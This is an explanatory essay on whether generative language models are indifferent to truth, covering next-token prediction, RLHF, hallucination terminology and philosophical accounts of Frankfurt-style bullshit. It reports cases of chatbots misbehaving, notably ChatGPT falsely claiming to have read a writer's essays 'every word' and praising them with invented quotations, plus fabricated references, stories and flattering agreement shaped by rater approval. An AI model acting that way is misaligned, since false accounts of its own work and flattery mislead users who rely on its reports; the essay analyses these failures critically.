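# Whether generative AI is indifferent to truth, and the evidence on hallucination and model collapse

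## How language models produce text, and what it means to be indifferent to truth

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The programs that produce text are large language models, and they run assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write fluently and are often right, but they also state falsehoods, in the same tone as facts. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some philosophers have argued that "error" is too generous a word for these falsehoods, because it implies an attempt to get things right. In their view, a language model produces all its text, whether true or false, without any concern for truth. They call the output bullshit, a term Harry Frankfurt defined precisely in *On Bullshit* (2005). *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) makes this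 charge. A related concern, model collapse, is that models trained on the output of earlier models lose quality or variety as a result. Assessing either claim requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### Predicting the next token

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The network first gives each token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

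To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Always choosing the most likely token produces dull, repetitive prose, while sampling from the unadjusted probabilities produces too many odd words, because unlikely tokens are so numerous that together they come up often. Developers therefore adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The program divides every raw score by this number before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and the output is nearly the same every time. At 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. Temperature changes how often the program chooses less likely words, but adds no information about which word is right.

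The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's parameters so that at each position it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They measure error by cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. If the next word was "all", the penalty is about 0.8 if the model gave it a probability of 0.44, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token follows the given text in the training data.

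No term in that formula refers to truth. A model learns many facts in pretraining because predicting the text well requires putting "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", and "2" after "The square root of 4 is". Jurafsky and Martin note that a model can, in the same way, pick up the habit of following "The professor said that" with "he".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, warn against making much of the word-by-word procedure, which can make a language model look like mere autocomplete. Any probability distribution over whole documents implies a distribution over next words, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. The target to which developers fit the probabilities does bear on truth, and in pretraining that target is the existing body of text.

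### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush", then the governor of Florida, then John McCain, and then fragments of web pages about internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, produced two coherent sentences on Bush and his terms of office.

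That further training, called post-training, usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers apply the same next-token objective to a smaller, carefully made set of questions and good answers, so that the model learns the format of an assistant. They then train it on people's preferences. A newer stage, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, improves performance in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

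Preference training most often means reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model, which scores the quality of any answer with a single number. The assistant then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This signal applies to whole answers instead of single tokens, and it discourages some answers as well as encouraging others. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want, and optimising too hard for it makes the model worse. An answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that the raters noticed it and preferred it.

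Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence that capabilities come largely from pretraining, and that common forms of post-training mostly make a useful answer more likely on the first attempt. Lambert accepts a similar view of light post-training but expects it to fail for the leading models. Post-training accounted for only about 5% of the computing used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the share has been growing since. If Lambert is right, an account of pretraining alone no longer describes the product that people use.

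### One question, from prompt to answer

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best open models, for Kalai's birthday. They asked it to give only the day and month, and to answer only if it knew.

The assistant software typically places such a question in a longer text, with general instructions before it and a marker after it showing that an answer should follow. The model then computes probabilities for the first token of that answer. If the question were about Einstein, whose birthday appears in a great many documents, nearly all the probability would be on the correct date. For a computer scientist's birthday, the model has learned the form of the answer (two digits, a hyphen, two digits) from its training text far better than the content, so the probability is spread over many dates. If the program draws "15", that token becomes part of the text.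 The model then computes probabilities for what follows an answer beginning with 15, and the program adds a hyphen and a month.

On three attempts, the model produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the true date is in autumn. A temperature near zero would have made the three answers agree without making them right. The model could also have produced "I don't know", which is another string of tokens with its own probability, though the usual ways of training and grading models do little to encourage that answer.

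### Hallucination, confabulation and calibration

Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, or a statement that contradicts the material the model was given. These two meanings developed separately. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word later came to cover factual errors in general.

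In one of their examples, an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them, so the output contradicts the supplied text. In another, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. That output contradicts the world, and no document is involved. An output can also meet one standard and fail the other. If a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives, it might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers on summarisation and question answering might disagree about whether that is a hallucination, with the former more likely to count it as one.

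Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to state which body of facts counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Without that, a claim that hallucinations fell by 40% is hard to interpret. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also finds that what a benchmark measures depends on the definition chosen. Researchers even define "extrinsic" hallucination differently. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues report, it is a statement that cannot be confirmed from the source, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues use the word for statements that contradict the training data or external reality.

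Some psychiatrists dislike the term "hallucination", which means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences to mistake for real ones. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, but see the likeness in observable behaviour, not in any shared mechanism. However, people who confabulate typically believe what they say, and the philosophers dispute whether a model believes anything. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" in a narrower and more testable sense, for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary,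 in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This definition fits Kalai's three birthdays but excludes a popular misconception that a model repeats every time.

Calibration is how well confidence matches the chance of being right, which is different from how often an answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from Dawid's 1982 work, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. But in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that spread its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays would be calibrated, but any date it printed would be wrong 364 times in 365. A reader who saw only "15-06" would not know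 the model was uncertain, because the confidence an answer's wording conveys can differ greatly from the probability the model computed for it.

### Frankfurt on the liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt's essay appeared in 1986 and became a short book in 2005. One of its central cases is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, a friend in Cambridge, had just had her tonsils out and told him when he visited that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that the reaction, if it happened, was absurd, but he sees a point in it. As Wittgenstein saw it, Pascal was "not even trying" to describe her feeling correctly, which is different from lying or making a mistake. For Frankfurt, this indifference to how things are is the essence of bullshit.

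The liar, by contrast, has to attend to the truth. He must think he knows what is true to invent a lie, and he must fit the lie to the facts around it to make it work. The bullshitter picks statements, or makes them up, to suit his purpose, and some may well be true. Frankfurt compares them to counterfeits, which are fake because of how they were made, even when they are exact copies. The liar hides that he wants others to believe what he takes to be false, while the bullshitter hides that the truth of his words is of no central interest to him.

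Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, reports a summary of this account by the philosopher Andreas Stokke, in four conditions:

1. The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true or false.
2. She does not care what her audience believes about it.
3. She does intend to deceive the audience about one thing, namely that she is bullshitting.
4. No one can bullshit and lie in the same act.

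Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he does not mind whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Later philosophers have offered counterexamples to each of the four conditions, so the list describes Frankfurt's view rather than an agreed definition.

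Frankfurt thinks bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because of what it does to the bullshitter. Liars and truth-tellers respond to the facts in opposite ways, but both keep track of them. Someone who keeps asserting whatever suits the moment may lose the habit of attending to facts at all. This is plausible, but Frankfurt cites no evidence for it, and it does not apply directly to software whose parameters stay fixed while it answers. He also writes that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about what they do not know. That remark applies more readily, since an assistant that receives questions on every subject is in something like that position.

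### Three questions about indifference

To call a language model indifferent to truth can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Whether the system lacks an attitude to truth is a question for the philosophy of mind. Indifference may be a state of not caring, or merely the absence of any attitude, and Fisher doubts that a mindless machine could be indifferent in the sense that requires a mental state. Merely lacking an attitude does not seem to be enough for bullshit, since stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" also lack attitudes, and nobody would call what they spell bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater address a related difficulty about intention by distinguishing hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which does not.

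Whether training rewards truth depends on the objectives and data, so we can answer the question without taking a view on minds. Pretraining rewards matching existing text, RLHF rewards answers that raters like, and training with verifiable rewards favors answers that a program can confirm are correct. The answer may therefore differ by training stage and by subject, for example between arithmetic and biography.

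Another question is whether a system's outputs depend on what it registers as true. A model may have internal signals that track whether a statement is true, and experiments can show whether its text varies with them. A pocket calculator has no attitude to truth, but its display depends on the correct sum. Fisher's politician, by contrast, might know that the town owes everything to its natural resources and still give the same speech, so what he says would not depend on what he knows.

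## The argument that language models produce bullshit

The charge is nearly as old as ChatGPT. In December 2022, within weeks of its release, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it "a consummate bullshitter" and added that he meant this in a technical sense. As Fisher reports, his example was a question about how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation, to which ChatGPT would happily supply a set of invented facts. Earlier that year Chirag Shah and Emily Bender had argued that nothing in the design of a language model handles arithmetic or reasoning about time, so that its right answers come from recombining its training text. In 2023 the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu wrote that ChatGPT was bullshitting, not hallucinating. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, worked the charge up into a full argument in *ChatGPT is bullshit*.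 It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers designed ChatGPT to produce convincing, human-like text, not to represent the world.
2. A system with that design has no concern for whether its output is true.
3. Any utterance that a speaker produces without concern for its truth is bullshit, whatever else the speaker intends.
4. Therefore ChatGPT's output is bullshit, including the parts that are true.

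Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend the step from ChatGPT's design to its lack of concern for truth by considering two possibilities. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it trivially has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and it is designed to be convincing. They allow that true sentences may be more likely continuations of a text than false ones, because people are right more often than chance. But a human bullshitter also gets plenty of things right, and has to in order to be convincing.

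### Why not "lie" or "hallucination"

To lie is to say something one believes is false, so ChatGPT could lie only if it had beliefs about the subject. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that it has such beliefs.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" makes several objections to the word "hallucination". One, which some psychiatrists share, is that a language model perceives nothing. Another is that the word suggests a malfunction, although the model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. The paper rejects "confabulation" for a similar reason, since that word implies that the model normally reports what it remembers and invents only when memory fails. It also warns that calling false outputs hallucinations will lead the public to expect better sources to fix the problem, and lets companies blame the model for defects in their own product.

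The fact that a language model produces true and false statements by the same process is weaker evidence of indifference to truth than it seems. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high in hard frost works the same way at every temperature, and a person who misremembers a date uses the same memory that supplies the correct ones, but it does not follow that either has no connection with the facts. A shared process does not show how closely the output depends on the facts, which is what matters.

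### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that Frankfurt's own examples do not fit his condition that the bullshitter must misrepresent what he is up to. Fania Pascal was surely not trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about how injured dogs feel. The advertisers who associated Marlboro smokers with the bravery of cowboys also did not need to pretend that they believed in the association.

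They therefore count anything produced with indifference to truth as bullshit. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit if not. This lets them make their main claim, that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, without deciding whether it has intentions.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" makes a conditional case that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Developers shaped ChatGPT by a process resembling artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection gives a thing functions that are directed at goals much as intentions are. The paper argues that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. If that counts as an intention, it is an intention to pass for someone with beliefs and purposes. The paper reaches the same result through Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means attributing beliefs and desires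 to a system because doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It argues that people will predict ChatGPT badly if they attribute to it a desire to tell the truth, and better if they attribute a desire to seem a normal conversational partner. The paper concedes that these arguments depend on controversial views about minds. It adds that someone involved is often trying to deceive anyway, such as a student who submits a generated essay.

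Imitating human speech does not by itself mislead anyone about an agenda, since most people who open a chatbot know that they are using software. A conversation from 2025 fits the description of hard bullshit better. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses screenshots published by the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. ChatGPT promised to read them as an editor would and called one "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays, and the lines it quoted were not hers. ChatGPT therefore made false statements about what it was doing, which is what Frankfurt's bullshitter deceives people about. Whether there was an intention behind those statements is a separate question, and a single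 conversation cannot show how common they are.

Other writers disagree on the question of intention. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and proposes an index to measure their indifference to truth. According to *Machine Bullshit*, Bergstrom prefers a definition based on the designers' intent, because he thinks AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

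### The claim about design, and what has aged

The claim that developers designed ChatGPT to convince people can refer to what they wanted or to what they trained it to do. It is doubtful as a claim about what they wanted. Stone and Stojnić quote OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2022 that they wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and who explained honesty as not fabricating information or misleading the user. The researchers may have failed to achieve this, but that doesn't show they didn't want it.

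The argument describes pretraining well, because the formula that developers minimise contains no term for truth. But *ChatGPT is bullshit* says little about later stages of training. It describes a model that predicts next words and receives feedback on whether the predictions were right, with little input from human researchers. That description was already incomplete in 2024, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences from the start. It is more incomplete now, because developers have since added training that rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

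Hicks, Humphries and Slater foresaw that language models would be connected to databases and search engines, and argued that this would not help. If developers train the model on the database, they only make text resembling its contents more probable. If they let the model consult the database, it has to write a query, interpret the result and put it into words, all by the same kind of prediction, so it may ask the wrong question or misreport the answer. They cite tests from 2023 in which Davis and Aaronson connected GPT-4 to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers to mathematical and factual questions. GPT-4 often struggled to put a problem in a form that Wolfram Alpha could accept. Their more basic objection is that the model would use the database to make its replies more convincing, and would not be trying to pass on what the database contains.

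The practical part of this argument describes software from 2023. Chatbots now commonly use retrieved documents, the output of other programs and step-by-step reasoning to produce a reply. Shah and Bender's remark that "No reasoning is involved" when a model gets a sum right is also dated, because they made it before developers trained models to work through problems and rewarded them for correct solutions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater knew that OpenAI was planning to train for step-by-step reasoning, but they doubted that it would solve the problem completely. They also wondered whether the result would still be a large language model or "some broader form of AI", which left open the possibility that their argument would not cover later products. Still, Guinzburg found that the old failures had not disappeared by the middle of 2025.

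The deeper objection does not depend on the date, but it is hard to maintain once the connection to the database works. Suppose a program's answer changes whenever the database entry changes, and it gives no answer when there is no entry. It is unclear what more the program would have to do to convey the information, unless conveying requires a mind, and whether it does is not a question about technology.

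### Indifference without a mind

Hicks, Humphries and Slater recognize that a lack of concern for truth is not enough to make something a bullshitter, since a rock lacks that concern too. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. They add that its design, unlike that of a pen or a dictionary, makes attempts at bullshit effective.

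One reply is that indifference is itself an attitude, so something that has never been capable of caring about the truth cannot be indifferent to it. A politician who disregards the truth is capable of caring about it, which is part of why we blame him. Fisher mentions this reply but grants, for the sake of argument, that the absence of an attitude is enough. Her own objection is that a bullshitter has to be a speaker. On the standard view, a speaker says something only if she has the right kind of intentions, which is why stones that happen to spell "hi" are not a greeting. If a language model has no intentions, then by the same standard it says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to. This is a problem for the argument by cases, which easily established soft bullshit on the supposition that ChatGPT has no mental states. On that same supposition, ChatGPT may not count as a speaker,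 and the definition of soft bullshit mentions one.

Fisher still maintains that language models produce bullshit. She notes that a model's reply has the same role in a conversation as a person's answer because developers built the model to fill that role and trained it on human text. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing propositional content in response to fact-seeking prompts without first assessing whether that content is true. Under this definition, whether a system bullshits depends on whether it includes a procedure for checking its content rather than on what it cares about.

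The restriction to fact-seeking prompts is an improvement, since someone who asks for a story is not asking for the truth. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) makes a similar point about apologies, which nobody expects to track truth as assertions do. A chatbot's apology may well be empty, but calling it bullshit requires a broader definition than Frankfurt's, such as one that includes indifference to whether the apology succeeds as an apology. The conclusion that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit is therefore too broad, even if the argument is sound for factual answers.

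To make the check Fisher wants, software might compare a finished draft with other sources and remove or flag the doubtful parts. Or it might recognise a factual question at the outset and pass it to a search engine or Wolfram Alpha, in which case she thinks ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting. The check still counts if it fails or uses poor sources, just as people who form beliefs on poor evidence and repeat them are wrong but not bullshitting. A system that checked its drafts and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting either, though Fisher thinks it might be doing something akin to lying.

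Her example concerns John Major, the former British prime minister. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time Major fell in a pond, an event she had never heard of. It produced a story in which Major missteps at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present, and ends up soaked but smiling. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was documented and that she might be misremembering. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds that other users could still get false accounts with the same or similar prompts.

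The two replies are not enough to establish what had changed. Further training could have made the model more likely to issue a denial after questions of this type without making it check the claim itself. This does not undermine Fisher's conclusion that language models can bullshit but need not, because that conclusion depends only on her definition and on the possibility of building in a check.

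The weak point of the definition is the word "assessed". A person asked for the capital of France says "Paris" without checking anything at that moment. Nobody calls this bullshit, because she learned it from sources she had some reason to trust. Yet Fisher counts unconstrained next-word generation as bullshitting even when it produces "Paris". If earlier learning can count as assessment for a person, we need a reason why training can never count for a model, especially training that rewarded only correct answers. Experiments could also show that a model internally registers whether a statement is true, in which case a check might not need an outside source.

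### Whether a model asserts anything

Fisher's repair assumes that a model's sentences mean something, which some philosophers deny. Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intention. Bender and her colleagues, who popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, deny that the output is meaningful and hold that readers supply the meaning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) accept that chatbots have intentions, and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that has beliefs and desires and makes assertions. If they are right, ChatGPT is a speaker, but its indifference to truth no longer follows trivially and has to be shown.

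Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires an intention to communicate, and they support this with two examples of human error. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. If a doctor means to text a child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends the message to a nurse, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions by testing a patient. Words get their meanings from the conventions of a language and the history of their use, whatever the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot selects words with that same history, so its sentences have their ordinary meanings. They compare it to a chess program, whose moves are real moves although it does not intentionally follow the rules.

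Critics of chatbots also need this result, because a sentence without meaning cannot be false. But it does not show that the chatbot is a speaker, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater need it to be. Stone and Stojnić expressly leave open whether the chatbot itself means or asserts what its sentences mean. They also think that retrieval, agentic processing and reasoning steps make it harder to find communicative intentions in these systems, since a reward model still guides the choice of output.

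Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot assert at all. Assertion here means a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word as part of a shared inquiry. The argument has these steps:

1. Cooperative speech requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
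2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect, and therefore of cooperative speech.
3. Assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best human examples do, and that requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
4. Therefore present language models cannot assert.

Almotahari argues that chatbots cannot have discursive respect for us because we don't owe them any in return. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, a person who receives respect ought to give it back, so if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still generating its reply owes it nothing.

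A human bullshitter ignores the norm that truth ought to govern what people assert, but at least understands it. Almotahari argues that models lack this understanding, so calling them bullshitters may be "overly charitable".

The argument depends heavily on our freedom to close the browser tab, but that freedom may show only that the program cannot be harmed, which is the explanation Almotahari finds plausible. A system could give careful weight to what a user wants to know, and reliably get it right, even if nobody can wrong it. Almotahari would not call this respect, and suggests that people may learn from chatbots somewhat as macaques learn from one another's reliable signals. This use of the word "assertion" is coherent, but it makes assertion depend on the speaker's moral standing, and someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer needs to know how accurate it is.

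*Assertion and Belief* (2026) reports experiments on whether 12 models grasp the norms of assertion. The tests used Moore's paradox, the oddness of sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models largely recognised the oddness, and as speakers they followed a norm of assertion. As listeners, however, they did not use that norm to work out what was wrong, and their reasoning traces suggested that they were recalling a rule instead. This counts against the idea that norms of assertion have no influence on what models produce. It also gives some support to Almotahari's doubt about understanding, although larger commercial models may behave differently.

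### Indifference in the reward

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) locates the indifference in the reward that developers use in training, so its argument does not require a mind or a speaker. DeVilling argues that raters in RLHF tend to prefer full, confident answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, and that the model learns to produce what they prefer. On this account, a communicative act is bullshit when the force of its claim depends on the impression it will make on the audience instead of on the evidence. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter" because nobody has to intend anything.

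In one example, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user objected that it had no access to real-time data, the model apologised and agreed that it could not know. DeVilling concludes that honesty has to be prompted. The apology is weak evidence that the model had the right answer available all along, because a model trained to please users would tend to agree with any objection. In an even weaker example, a user asked for code that used a "hypothetical" library called FastJSON, and the model supplied it. The user had invited the invention, but not the model's claim that the library was much faster than the standard one.

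DeVilling is more persuasive on the difference between calibration and what the paper calls humility. Suppose that a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every reply as "The answer is X", the user cannot tell that 15 of them are likely to be wrong. DeVilling proposes that developers reward models for matching the confidence of their wording to the strength of the evidence, so that the ratio of the two is close to one. DeVilling admits that measuring the strength of the evidence is an unsolved problem.

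DeVilling's version of the charge has a practical advantage over that of Hicks, Humphries and Slater because it can be tested. If the fault lies in the reward, changing the reward should change the behaviour. DeVilling's version also places the fault at a different stage, so it would not apply to a base model, which no rater has judged, whereas theirs would.

However, DeVilling overstates the case in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward, since raters notice some errors, especially on subjects they can check. The paper makes a conceptual argument without new data, and it covers only RLHF, not training that rewards only verifiably correct answers. Rewarding approval also doesn't determine how a system arrives at a particular answer. Similarly, many reporters check their facts even though newspapers depend on pleasing their readers.

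## Judging the text or the system's purpose instead of the speaker

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, Fisher and DeVilling look for bullshit in how a statement came about, whether in the speaker's attitude, a missing check or a badly chosen reward. Philosophers call such accounts process-based. Output-based accounts define bullshit by faults in the statement itself, whoever or whatever produced it. This approach is older than chatbots. In *Further into Bullshit*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen noted that the dictionary gives the noun two meanings, "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". He thought Frankfurt had analysed something close to insincere talk, and he analysed nonsense instead.

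### Faults in the text

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan applied the output-based approach to chatbots in *Cut the crap* (2025), a reply to "ChatGPT is bullshit". They agree that language models produce some bullshit. But models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so Gunkel and Coghlan think it is misleading to call these models wholly indifferent to it, and indifference then cannot explain the bullshit the models still produce. They also object that the charge of indifference humanises the software, since a human bullshitter could care about the truth and a model perhaps could not, and that it condemns every output alike. They would instead look for flaws in the text, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic, shallowness and false profundity.

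Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, finds these reasons strong but not decisive, because some of them might not apply to a more sophisticated process-based account. Some arguably don't apply to Fisher's account, since Fisher condemns only factual answers that the system has not checked.

Wyatt tests the accounts on two cases. In one, a philosopher asks ChatGPT for five articles from the last ten years on deflationary theories of truth, which hold roughly that calling a statement true adds little to simply making the statement. ChatGPT lists five, but a search shows that none of them exists. In the other, the philosopher uploads a draft article to Claude and asks it to review the draft as a hard-headed referee for *Mind*, a leading journal, would. The report identifies serious flaws that the philosopher had missed, and the article improves.

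Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both replies bullshit, because both came from a process they regard as indifferent to truth. On Fisher's account, the list is bullshit unless ChatGPT looked for the articles. Whether the report is bullshit depends on whether Claude assessed its criticisms before giving them, which the philosopher cannot tell by reading it. On an output-based account, the list is bullshit and the report is not, which is what most people would say.

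However, people can reach that verdict only after checking. Before searching for the five articles, the philosopher needs a reason to doubt them, which has to come from knowing how chatbots produce references or how often those references are wrong.

### Hot air and failed contributions

Gunkel and Coghlan do not develop their account in detail, so Wyatt turns to one that Florian Cova published in 2024. Cova starts with a visitor to a pompous French restaurant who speaks little French and points at the menu. The waiter announces the "Prince of the Seas", served in a sauce named after the fruits of Provence, which turns out to be sardines in oil. The waiter's words are surely bullshit, yet whoever wrote the menu meant the name to match what was on the plate, and an experienced diner could have guessed the dish from it.

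Cova concludes that bullshit need not be false or involve indifference to truth. He defines an assertion as bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent inquirer who looked closely would find the contribution much less interesting. An interesting contribution answers a question that matters to the people involved, in a surprising or illuminating way. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot an obvious fallacy and knows what most people around them know. Looking closely means working out what the assertion means and seeking easily accessible information on whether it is true and non-trivial, or at least reasonably supported.

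The five invented articles fail this inspection in minutes. So do DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday, because anyone who asked again would get a different date. Cova's definition works less well for a falsehood that survives easy checks, such as a wrong date that a model repeats every time and several websites have copied. Such an error does more harm than an obvious one but may not count as bullshit under it.

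Wyatt proposes a simpler definition, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. An assertion is more likely to be bullshit if it is trivial, vague, irrelevant, misleading, poorly supported or fabricated, because each of these flaws makes it less likely to help. The list of articles doesn't help someone looking for real articles, while the referee's report does what the philosopher wanted.

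The simplified definition counts some honest mistakes as bullshit. A conscientious librarian who misremembers a shelf number and sends a reader to the wrong floor has furthered none of the reader's aims, so her mistake would qualify. Frankfurt's concept was useful because it separated bullshit from mistakes, and critics of the word "hallucination" relied on that difference. The definition may also excuse too much. Wyatt holds that the waiter's words do not help the visitor choose a dish, but they do reveal that it comes from the sea, which would help a visitor who is allergic to fish. Cova's looser standard, "much less interesting", fits the sardine example better.

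A lucky guess is also a problem. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right birthday, the answer would have furthered the inquiry, even though the model produced it the same way as the wrong ones. Wyatt's separate definition of bullshitting as an activity can deal with this. A system is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not, even if the output is useful this time.

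Wyatt illustrates the point with Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved. Suppose developers train a model only on medical articles published since 2000, and train it to answer every question. If asked what year Hemings was born, it is disposed to produce bullshit. A model does not have this disposition if it is trained on a large body of early American history and trained to answer only when it has the information. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters in some contexts but not in others.

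This turns the charge into a question about error rates in particular subjects, which researchers can measure. But the threshold of one half is arbitrary. A model that gave useless answers to four in ten questions about drug doses would not be bullshitting by this standard, even though no hospital should use it.

### What a chatbot is for

Another group of critics accepts Frankfurt's concept but denies that it applies to software. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, argues that recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting, and that anyone making this charge should first understand both what such systems are and what bullshit is. One reason for caution is that the systems lack the intentions and aims of Frankfurt's bullshitter. This counts against calling their output hard bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries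 and Slater defined soft bullshit so that it does not require an intention to mislead.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, goes further and argues that Frankfurt's concept is a moral one, applying only to someone who disregards truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but is not bullshitting, and Routledge argues that chatbots also have no motive that threatens the truth. This requirement seems too strict, because one of Frankfurt's central cases is Fania Pascal, who had no evident ulterior motive when she compared herself to a run-over dog. A theatre audience also knows not to take the lines as information, whereas someone who asks a chatbot when an event happened usually wants to know the actual date.

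Routledge's comparison with a compass is more helpful. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but people can use it to find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge says the accuracy of this indirect tracking depends on the training data and on fine-tuning. Navigators can correct a compass reading because charts give the angle between magnetic and true north at each place. Chatbot users have no such chart, and a chatbot's errors vary by subject and even by the wording of the question.

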